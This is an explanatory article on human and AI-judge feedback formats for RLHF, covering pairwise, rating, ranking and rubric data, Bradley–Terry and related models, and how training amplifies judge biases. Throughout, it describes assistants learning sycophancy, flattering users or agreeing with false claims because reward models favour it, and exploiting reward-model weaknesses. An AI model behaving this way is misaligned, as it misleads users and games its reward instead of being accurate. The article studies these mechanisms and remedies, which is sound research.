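# Pairwise, absolute and listwise human feedback: the shortcuts each format invites

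## The formats and how a verdict becomes a training signal

Companies train chat assistants in stages. A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers written by people, and finally to produce answers that judges like. This last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), exists partly because qualities such as tact or clarity have no single correct wording to imitate. Another reason, given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

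The feedback format determines whether a judge chooses between two answers, scores one, ranks several, or describes what is wrong with one. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model used in a person's place. Both can respond to features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length, confident tone, compliments to the user or position on the screen. Some formats may reduce this effect, but it is hard to tell whether they make verdicts more accurate or only less sensitive to all differences between answers, including differences in quality.

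### One question in four formats

Suppose a user asks in which year the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. One answer reads, in full, "It opened in 1889." Another congratulates the user on a wonderful question, spends three sentences on the ironwork and the view, and gives the year as 1887, which is when construction began. The plain answer is better, because the user wanted a year and 1887 is wrong. For the ranking, add a fuller answer (1889, for the World's Fair in Paris) and a bad one (1925). A judge who checks the date and a judge in a hurry might respond like this:

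| Format | The judge's task | Careful judge | Hurried judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two answers | Plain | Flattering |
| Absolute rating | Score each answer from 1 to 7 | Plain 6, flattering 3 | Plain 5, flattering 6 |
| Listwise ranking | Order all four answers | Fuller, plain, flattering, bad | Flattering, fuller, plain, bad |
| Critique | Write what is right or wrong with the flattering answer | "Gives the year building began. The compliment adds nothing." | "Friendly and full of detail." |

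Each format has variants. A pairwise choice may include a tie option or degrees of preference. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, whose even number of steps rules out a tie. Both scales record how the two answers compare, so neither answer gets its own score, even though the scales look like ratings. Anthropic reduced its eight points to a win or loss before training. An absolute rating can have just two steps, as with the thumbs up or down under a chatbot's reply.

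A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise verdicts, and a choice of only the best gives three. Both require the judge to read four answers instead of two. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes rankings as richer than pairwise comparisons and more of a burden on annotators.

A critique is free-form, which makes it informative but awkward to use. A rubric is a list of criteria fixed in advance, which are scored separately and then added up. For an answer about the Eiffel Tower, the criteria might be that the year is right and that the answer avoids irrelevant matter. Subtracting one answer's total from another's gives a pairwise verdict, but the totals can't be recovered from that verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a preference alone doesn't show which criteria an answer met.

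A company can collect several formats at once. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker NVIDIA did so for the dataset they released with *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose between the answers on a graded scale without a tie and wrote down their reasons. The ratings are absolute in form, though annotators could see the rival answer when they gave them.

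### From verdicts to a trained assistant

Training starts when the company gathers prompts, has its current model answer them, and gives the answers to judges. Lambert stresses that the answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models have different tendencies, and verdicts on one model's tendencies transfer poorly to another's.

The assistant writes far more answers during training than judges can score, so engineers fit a reward model to predict how good the judges would find a new answer. They usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. How they fit the model depends on whether the feedback is pairwise, absolute or listwise.

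For pairwise choices the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two hidden quality scores into the chance that one answer beats the other:

P(plain beats flattering) = σ(r_plain − r_flattering), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores the plain answer 2 and the flattering one 1, the formula gives the plain answer a 73% chance of winning. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what the judge in fact chose:

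pairwise loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With these scores the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the plain answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the flattering one. The loss is low when the model scores the chosen answer far enough above the rejected one to make the judge's choice likely. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1.

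For absolute ratings the usual loss is the squared error:

rating loss = (r − judge's rating)²

With absolute ratings, the model is trained to predict the judge's score. If the judge gave a 6 and the model predicts 4.5, the squared-error loss is 2.25, regardless of how other answers scored. The loss therefore depends on the absolute level of the score, which is affected by how each judge interprets the scale.

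The pairwise loss and the squared error also treat disagreement differently. If two of three judges prefer the flattering answer, the pairwise loss is smallest when that answer's score is about 0.69 higher than the other's, the gap at which the formula predicts a win two times in three. If the three judges instead rate the flattering answer 6, 6 and 3, the squared error is smallest when the predicted rating is their average, 5. Neither loss gives the dissenting judge more weight, even if only that judge knew enough to spot an error such as a wrong date.

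Rankings enter training either as a set of pairs or through an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. Critiques need a different kind of reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset paper, compares conventional reward models with generative ones, which write a critique of an answer and then score the answer based on that critique.

In the last step the training program adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

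maximise: average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its answers have moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against an assistant that exploits weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, uses the same logistic loss but trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

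*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known result that the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards it. Suppose an assistant flatters in one answer out of ten and answers plainly in the rest, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. The flattering share rises to 23% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3, so a modest tilt in the reward can make flattery the assistant's usual behaviour. The effect nearly vanishes if the starting model almost never flatters, because there is then little to multiply.

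### Two ways in for a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that makes the judge's verdict more favourable without improving the answer, so a learner can exploit it. The term comes from research on image classifiers, some of which recognised objects by their backgrounds. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies it to reward models, where shortcuts include wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting, stock phrases and markers of confidence.

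The most obvious source of a shortcut is the judge. When a hurried judge prefers an answer for its compliment and three extra sentences, the reward model learns to score answers with those features higher. Shapira and colleagues trace this process from a bias among the people who label the data, to a reward that favours agreement, to an assistant that agrees more. In their analysis, optimization amplifies the bias but does not create it. Length seems to behave the same way. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for longer answers already present in the verdicts.

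A shortcut can also arise when every judge is careful. If judges care only about whether an explanation is right and complete, the answers they choose will still be longer on average, because complete explanations tend to run longer. A reward model can then lower its loss by scoring length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case under the assumption that preferences depend on quality alone. An irrelevant feature still gains weight if it differs on average between winners and losers, or if it varies with real differences in quality. Both are properties of the answers in the dataset, so more data of the same kind does not help. Adding ties does help. These are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner picked at random.

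This second route can also teach a model to agree with the user. If most users in a dataset are right about most things, good answers will mostly agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that such data can reward agreement because the user is right and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

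Longer answers can win because the judge favors length or because the longer answers tend to be better. A table of verdicts alone makes these hard to tell apart, so one has to lengthen an answer without improving it and ask the judge again. A new format changes what the judge does, and may make the judge harder to sway. It can do little about a correlation between length and quality in the answers themselves, except perhaps when the judge also gives reasons, as in a critique or a rubric.

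### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when correction or restraint was called for. Agreeing with a user who correctly suggests 1889 is not sycophantic, but it would be if the user had suggested 1887. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this failure inappropriate agreement and measure it with an AI judge. The judge first checks whether the user's claim is sound, then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags only replies that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On 299 examples, the judge's result matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

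Researchers disagree about how broadly to define sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues define it as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the user gave a cue, the reply moved toward it, and the move reduced accuracy, scrutiny or due correction. This definition doesn't require a factual error, but warmth alone does not qualify. It suits a comparison of formats better, because a compliment can sway a judge even when every fact in the answer is correct.

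Flattery and false agreement seem to be separate behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used prompts in which the user claims, for instance, that 18 − 12 = 5. They found distinct patterns of activity inside several language models for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user, and they could strengthen or weaken each while barely changing the others. A feedback format that curbs false agreement might therefore leave flattery unchanged.

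### Reliability, cost and exposure

Reliability is how consistent verdicts are across judges or over time. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for their raw graded comparisons. They then kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the pairs where even those diverged widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. This filtering removes careless judges, but it can also remove a judge who disagrees with the others because only that judge checked the facts.

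Verdicts can be reliable and still be wrong, or measure something other than what the buyer wanted. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, re-examined 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated from 1 to 5. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at only 0.01 to 0.07. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, so they were useless for ranking systems. The experts were not necessarily right, and they had seen one another's scores before their second round. Still, both panels would have passed a check on agreement among their own members.

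Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a whole panel of annotators working under the same strain might drift toward, say, more soothing answers. Neither averaging nor agreement checks would reveal this shared bias. They have a plan to test the hypothesis but no results yet.

Cost is the time and money needed to get a usable verdict. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for preference data at about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, with more of the data wasted in early batches than in later ones. The price of a single verdict can be misleading, because a ranking takes longer than a choice but contains more comparisons, and having to repeat a cheap verdict five times cancels the savings.

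Exposure to shortcuts is how far the verdict moves when only an irrelevant feature changes. We can measure it by adding just the compliment to the plain answer and checking whether its rating rises or it starts to win. The result means little unless we also know how far the verdict moves when a relevant feature changes, such as the year from 1889 to 1887. A judge who gives every answer a 4 is cheap, perfectly repeatable and immune to flattery, but useless because the ratings don't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

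### What developers use in 2026

Pairwise choice remains the default for preference data. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer. Ratings are kept as secondary data, and written critiques are rarely used extensively. Arena, the public site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots or choose a tie, has built a business on the format, with annualized revenue of about $100 million.

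Training runs increasingly combine the formats. The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) writes an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each from 1 to 5, and then compares them on a scale from 1 to 6. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model of this type to compare every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality to keep answers from getting longer.

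Rubrics have spread too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports often document them only in part. A developer may also train with one format and test with another. DeepSeek uses rubric-guided data in training, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports comparisons as wins, losses and ties. On 168 hard factual questions, the model with agentic search beat the same model with simpler retrieval 102 times, lost 33 times and tied 33 times.

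The developers of the leading models have not made public how much of their feedback comes from people and how much from AI judges. According to Lambert, no developer has yet released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

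## What measurement theory predicts for each format

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952 and has an older relative, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Both treat a verdict as a noisy reading of something hidden. Each answer has a true quality, the judge's impression of it wobbles, and the judge picks whichever answer makes the better impression at that moment. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the two models as members of one family:

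P(A beats B) = F((w_A − w_B) / s)

Here w_A and w_B are the two qualities and s is the amount of noise. F is a curve that turns the gap into a probability. Thurstone used the cumulative normal curve, and Bradley and Terry the logistic one. With s at 1, the one-point lead that gave a 73% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry gives 84% under Thurstone. The curves almost coincide if we stretch one of them by a factor of about 1.7, so the choice between them seldom matters. The matching model of an absolute rating is simpler, since the judge just reports the impression:

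rating of A = w_A + noise

### What cancels in a comparison

As with the pairwise loss, the odds depend only on the gap between the two qualities, so subtracting 3 from both does not change them. Suppose two answers both give 1887 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, an error that lowers each from 5 points to 2. One also opens with a compliment that adds 0.2 to the judge's impression. The gap is 0.2, just as it would be if both had the year right, and if the judge's noise is small, the compliment determines which answer wins.

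The error shows up again when someone compares either answer with one that gives 1889. But pairwise data cannot reveal a flaw that every answer to a prompt shares. This is a realistic worry when all the answers come from the model in training, because a model that gets a fact wrong once may well get it wrong every time.

Rankings also can't reveal a bonus shared by every answer. The usual model for them, Plackett–Luce, gives each answer a chance of coming first in proportion to e^w, then repeats the draw among the rest for second place, and so on. Adding the same amount to every w leaves these probabilities unchanged. If four answers are equal except that one has a bonus of 0.2, that one comes first 29% of the time instead of 25%. Against a single equal rival, the same bonus would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which multiplies its odds by the same factor. Shah and colleagues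 also find that asking for the best of several answers instead of the better of two changes the estimation error only by a constant factor, as long as the list stays short, and they cite advice from psychology to stop at seven.

### What a rating keeps, and what it lets in

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, model a rating as a comparison with a hidden threshold instead of a rival answer. An answer gets a good rating if it beats the threshold and a bad one otherwise. This explains why a shared flaw stays visible in ratings. Both answers with the wrong year fall below the same fixed threshold, so both get a 2.

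The mark is not really fixed, though. A more realistic formula has extra terms:

rating = quality + judge's leniency + effect of the prompt + noise

A sound answer worth 5 points might lose 1 point to a strict judge and 2 more to a hard prompt, on which even good answers look thin. Its rating is then 2, the same rating an average judge gave the answer with the wrong year on an easy prompt. In a comparison, both answers have the same judge and prompt, so subtracting one score from the other removes the unwanted effects of strictness and difficulty. It also removes the flaw the answers share, which is useful information.

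Correcting scores by subtracting each judge's estimated leniency requires many ratings per judge and assumes that leniency takes a simple form. John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, tried this on the reviewers' scores and reported that it generally did significant harm.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how many raters are needed to rank items when each rater's leniency is unknown. In their model, all raters agree on the order of the items, and each gives a thumbs up to every item above a personal threshold. One rater therefore splits the items into two groups, and two items in the same group stay tied until another rater's threshold falls between them. The number of raters needed for a near-perfect ranking of n items grows as n², whereas sorting by comparison takes about n log n comparisons.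 For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 raters against fewer than 700 comparisons. For a rough ranking, with each item within a fixed distance of its true place, the number of raters grows only in proportion to n. The model contains no noise or disagreement, so the whole difference comes from the coarse scale and the unknown thresholds.

A rubric addresses this problem by writing the threshold down. A criterion such as "gives the right year" leaves a judge less room for leniency than "is helpful". These models can't represent a critique until someone converts it to a number.

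Ratings can still be informative when reviewers' leniency is unknown, even in the worst case. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who are each randomly assigned one of two items to score. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse item scores 0.1, a gap of 0.8. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, it scores 0.7 and the better item scores 0.3, a gap of 0.4. Always trusting the higher score is right half the time, but in this example the gap is larger when the higher score is right.

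But whenever the worse item gets the higher score, swapping the reviewers would produce a larger gap in favor of the better item, because each reviewer, however odd their scale, scores the better item higher. So a rule that picks the higher-scored item more often when the gap is larger does better than a coin flip. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, it is right about 54% of the time here. Scores on unknown scales therefore contain more than each reviewer's own ranking, contrary to a common belief. The gain is small, though, and one reviewer who read both items could have said which was better.

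### A bonus of 0.2 points

Suppose that polish (a compliment, some bold type) adds 0.2 points to a judge's impression, and that two answers are otherwise equal. A noise-free judge who has to choose between them picks the polished answer every time. If the same judge instead rates each answer in whole numbers, impressions of 4.1 and 4.3 both become a 4, while 4.4 and 4.6 become a 4 and a 5. The ratings differ only if a rounding point falls between the two impressions. If impressions are spread evenly along the scale, this happens in 20% of cases, and the other 80% are ties.

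It looks as though the rating has resisted the shortcut. The trouble is that a real difference of 0.2 gets the same treatment:

| Plain answer's real advantage | Bonus for polish | Forced choice | Whole-number ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | Polished wins always | Polished ahead in 20%, tie in 80% |
| 0.2 | 0 | Plain wins always | Plain ahead in 20%, tie in 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Polished wins always, wrongly | Polished ahead in 10%, tie in 90% |
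| 0.3 | 0.2 | Plain wins always, rightly | Plain ahead in 10%, tie in 90% |
| 2 | 0.2 | Plain wins always | Plain ahead always |

When two rounded ratings differ, they favor the same answer a forced choice would have, so rounding never turns a wrong verdict into a right one. It can still raise the share of right verdicts among those that aren't ties, because large gaps remain after rounding more often than small ones, and a small bonus from a shortcut rarely reverses a large gap. This helps when shortcuts add little to the rating and the answers differ a lot in quality, but it helps less as the answers get closer. How often real judges give ties depends on the judge and the scale.

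Averaging also removes this protection. When answers are otherwise equal, the polished ones score one point higher in 20% of cases and the same in the other 80%, so over many ratings they average 0.2 points higher, which is the full bonus. A reward model trained with squared error fits the average, so it can learn to reward polish even though most individual ratings show no effect. If individual ratings scatter by about one point, about 200 ratings of polished answers and 200 of plain ones are enough to distinguish a 0.2-point gap from noise.

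One exception is when every judge has the same impressions, 4.1 and 4.3, and rounds them the same way, because the answers then tie however many ratings are collected. Scatter from the judges' noise, their thresholds or the variety of answers restores the difference. Even scatter may not help at the top of the scale, since an answer that already gets the maximum from everyone can't score higher. Fageot and colleagues mention this saturation as a particular problem for recommender systems, which need to tell the best items apart. When rounding or saturation hides the bonus, it also hides a real difference of the same size.

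Pairwise win rates show the size of a difference only if the judge is noisy. A noiseless judge picks the better answer every time, whether the gap is 0.2 or 2, so slightly better polish would look as important as getting the year right. In Thurstone's model, with s (the standard deviation of the noise in the judged difference) set to 1, the better answer wins 58% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 98% when it is 2. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those rates would put the scores about 0.3 and 3.8 apart.

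### When comparing beats scoring

Ratings can be worse than comparisons, even though anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work on pairwise estimation, reports crowd experiments in which people's direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores, so the two kinds of data have different noise. The paper explains that the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information, would rule this out only if people compared by scoring both items and subtracting.

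They then ask how low the noise of comparisons must be to make up for the coarser answer. Their yardstick is minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimation method on the least favourable set of true qualities. With d answers and n verdicts, spread evenly, the expected squared error per answer is

from ratings: (d / n) × s_r²

from comparisons: C × (d / n) × s_c²

where s_r and s_c are the noise of a rating and of a comparison. Both errors shrink at the same rate as verdicts accumulate. Which format is better therefore doesn't depend on how many answers or verdicts there are (given enough of them), only on the noise and on the factor C.

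The proof bounds C only loosely. At best it guarantees that C is no more than 80, and this limit rises steeply if the answers differ a lot in quality relative to the noise. These bounds guarantee that comparing is better only if a rating has at least 80 times the variance of a comparison. Shah and colleagues leave tighter constants to future work.

A standard large-sample calculation gives a more usable figure for C, about 0.79 when the answers are nearly equal in quality. With equal numbers of verdicts, comparing then works better than rating if a comparison has less than about 1.13 times the noise of a rating. A judge who compared two answers by silently scoring both and subtracting would have 1.41 times the noise, so rating would work better. If a comparison takes as much work as two ratings, because the judge has to read two answers, the limit drops to about 0.8. The case for comparing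 therefore depends on people doing it with less noise than they would by subtracting two scores. Shah and colleagues recommend testing this by collecting a few verdicts of each kind on items whose true values are known.

These formulas only account for noise, which averages out, while the bias from a shortcut does not. If every judge adds 0.2 for polish, ratings and comparisons both converge on quality plus 0.2, and the less noisy format converges faster. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) includes bias, in a simplified setting where a learner makes one decision at a time. In that analysis, preferences do better than ratings when the bias in ratings is extreme, but they have no provable advantage when bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both kinds of feedback.

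Ratings and comparisons can be combined. Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items and a fixed budget, spending some of it on ratings to find the promising items and the rest on comparisons among those. In one version, the items were sorted into five known groups, and a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget, a measure of accuracy that gives the top items most weight rose from about 0.6 for either format alone to over 0.9 for a mixture, and any split between 10% and 90% worked about equally well. The ratings all refer to one threshold, so they quickly separate good items from bad but distinguish poorly among the best. In another simulation, with random pairs, equal weight for all items, and the same budget use for a rating as for a comparison, mixing brought no gain and comparisons alone did slightly better. The simulated judges had no shared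 bias, so these results don't bear directly on shortcuts.

### How training turns a tilt into a habit

What happens to a bonus of 0.2 once it is in the reward? Shapira and colleagues answer this for sycophancy, with mathematics that applies to any behaviour one can measure in an answer. Their covariance theorem gives the change in how common the behaviour is after training:

change = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

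Here g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, r is the reward, β is how strongly training pushes towards it, and Z is the average of e^(βr). The covariance and the average are over the starting model's own answers. So the behaviour spreads exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, it tends to go with a high e^(βr). For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting rate p, the formula becomes

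change = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for answers with and without the behaviour. The earlier example, in which flattery started at 10% and earned one extra point, works the same way for agreement with a false claim. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.17, which gives the same rise to 23%. A bonus of only 0.2 does the same at β = 5.

Under weak training pressure (small β), agreement rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the average can give the wrong prediction, because e^(βr) magnifies rare high rewards. Suppose agreeing answers always get 1, while correcting answers get 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Correcting answers then average only 0.5, and at β = 0.1 agreement does rise. At β = 1, the few excellent corrections outweigh the zeros and agreement falls. Similarly, a few flattering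 answers with exceptional rewards can make agreement rise even if agreeing answers have the lower average.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this best-of-N method, the change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher than this one's. The change depends only on the order of the rewards. If the 10% of answers that agree outrank all the corrections, however small the gap, best-of-8 returns an agreeing answer 57% of the time. A tiny bonus is harmless only if real differences in reward usually outweigh it.

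None of this depends on whether the reward comes from pairs, ratings, a rubric or a handwritten formula. Shapira and colleagues use pairs to explain where the gap comes from. For mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it, they average the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly, this average equals the mean gap in the learned reward. A positive average then means that weak training will increase sycophancy.

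The average log-odds can be negative even when the win rate is above 50%. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10%, which contain blatant falsehoods, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but their average log-odds is slightly negative because a near-certain loss counts for much more than a narrow win. In a Bradley–Terry reward, near-universal rejection of a few sycophantic answers can therefore outweigh a mild preference for the rest.

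If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the judges, their tilt towards agreement may not carry over to the reward. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the model can't, for example, represent a cycle in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt still carries over if it is large compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. They also construct a case in which the judges' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

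This step is simpler for absolute ratings. With enough data, the mean gap is the average rating of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, so any bonus judges give for agreement adds directly to the gap. The theorems still allow that ratings could produce less sycophancy than pairwise choices, either because judges who see one answer at a time favor agreement less or because the bonus is smaller relative to what they award for accuracy.

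Judges may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes feedback more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as chatbot users do when they vote. They haven't tested this.

Their proposed remedy is a penalty on agreement, which applies only to prompts where the user is wrong:

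λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

In the earlier example this comes to 1, the same as the bonus for agreeing, and the sycophancy rate returns to 10%. Of the corrections that stop sycophancy from increasing, this one changes the trained assistant least. It doesn't reduce sycophancy below the starting rate, so an already sycophantic assistant stays that way. It also needs a detector that can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and an assistant in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. As with the covariance theorem, the format of the original feedback makes no difference.

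Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the team applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

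The direction of the effect is more certain than the 30 to 40% figure. The instructions to agree also made answers more encouraging, and the experiment didn't control for length or warmth, so part of the gap may come from rewarding style rather than agreement. All three reward models were trained on pairwise comparisons, so the experiments can't show whether training on ratings would have produced a smaller effect.

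### The case for recording strength

A pairwise choice also omits how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this matters more than any particular bias. Their example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three prompts, although A is plainly the better model.

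An impossibility theorem shows that no training method that uses only the direction of preferences can pick the best available model in every case. The same wins and losses can fit developers with different priorities, including one who cares most about style. Collecting more data of this kind or using more careful judges doesn't help. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) similarly assumes unlimited comparisons free of noise and bias, so any remaining shortfall must come from the format.

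Whitfill and Slocum dispute the common claim that Bradley–Terry recovers the strength of a preference from win rates. First, a win rate measures how much judges agree, not how much is at stake. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the win rates are similar even though the second preference matters far more. Second, most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so there is no win rate to use. A reward model can partly get around this by pooling similar pairs, but the strength it infers then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

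Xiao and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about single verdicts. They show that if one answer beats every other, the reward fitted to single verdicts gives it the top score. The results are compatible because pairwise data can be good for finding the best answer to one prompt without showing how much that prompt matters compared with another.

The easiest way to record the strength of a preference is a graded comparison. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives each grade a value between 0 and 1 and trains the reward model to match it. If "slightly better" counts as 0.6 and "better" as 0.95, the loss is smallest when the two scores are 0.4 apart for "slightly better" and 2.9 apart for "better". Merging the two grades into a plain win loses this information. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, which is to include the strength in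 the loss as a margin between the two scores. In the example with polish, a judge who marks the 0.2 advantage as "slightly better" gives the shortcut a small weight instead of a full win, and the judge's leniency still cancels out.

Grades have no natural unit, however. A 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as a 1, and "slightly better" may mean different things to different judges. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of the other, and train the reward model so that the gap between its scores matches that amount. They prove that with complete data this always picks the best model, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much they have already spent. The method also rescales each person's amounts to a common spread, which brings back a version of the calibration problem, since someone who cares more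 about these answers ends up with the same spread as everyone else.

When judges state how much they would pay to get one answer instead of the other, the label still measures a difference, so a wrong year that appears in both answers cancels out, as it does in a plain choice. Recording the strength of a preference reduces the effect of a shortcut only if judges are better at sensing the size of a difference than its direction. A judge who prefers the flattering answer but would pay only ten cents for the compliment does little harm, but if the compliment feels worth five dollars, the label includes that full amount.

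## What psychometrics found about ratings, forced choices and comparisons

Psychologists and examiners have spent a century measuring things that have no physical unit, such as personality, attitudes and essay quality. Their field, psychometrics, has evidence on what the models above leave out. In those models, a judge adds a fixed amount of leniency and some random noise, but real people distort ratings in more specific ways.

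### How people bend a scale

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser (1981) gave opposite statements to two random groups in an American survey. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 57% of the other agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 117%, so roughly 17% or more would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. A judge who has to say whether an answer "is helpful" may also tend to agree, while a judge choosing between two answers has no statement to agree with.

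Some people favor the ends of a rating scale, and others favor its middle. Two judges may have the same opinion of ten answers, but one rates them from 1 to 7 and the other from 3 to 5. When their ratings are averaged, the first judge contributes three times as much as the second to the differences between answers. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), who studied consumers in 11 European countries, attributed about 8% of the variance in questionnaire scores to such habits, including acquiescence.

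Differences in leniency also make ratings measurably worse. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used marks that 17 examiners had each given to the same 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England sit at 16. A single examiner's mark for an essay correlated at 0.48 with the pupil's coursework mark. When they subtracted each examiner's average and divided by that examiner's spread, which removes differences in leniency and in the use of extreme marks, the correlation rose to 0.51. A correction for leniency did harm when Langford tried it on conference reviews. Correcting the marks probably helped here because every examiner had marked the same 150 essays, which is enough to estimate an examiner's habits well.

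The correction would work less well for an examiner who became stricter during the week, because no single number would describe that examiner's leniency. A comparison avoids most of this problem because the judge reads both answers at about the same time.

The halo effect is harder to remove. Thorndike (1920) found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique correlated at 0.31 with those for intelligence and at 0.39 with those for leadership. He thought these correlations were too high to be real. An officer's general impression of a man had apparently influenced every rating he gave him.

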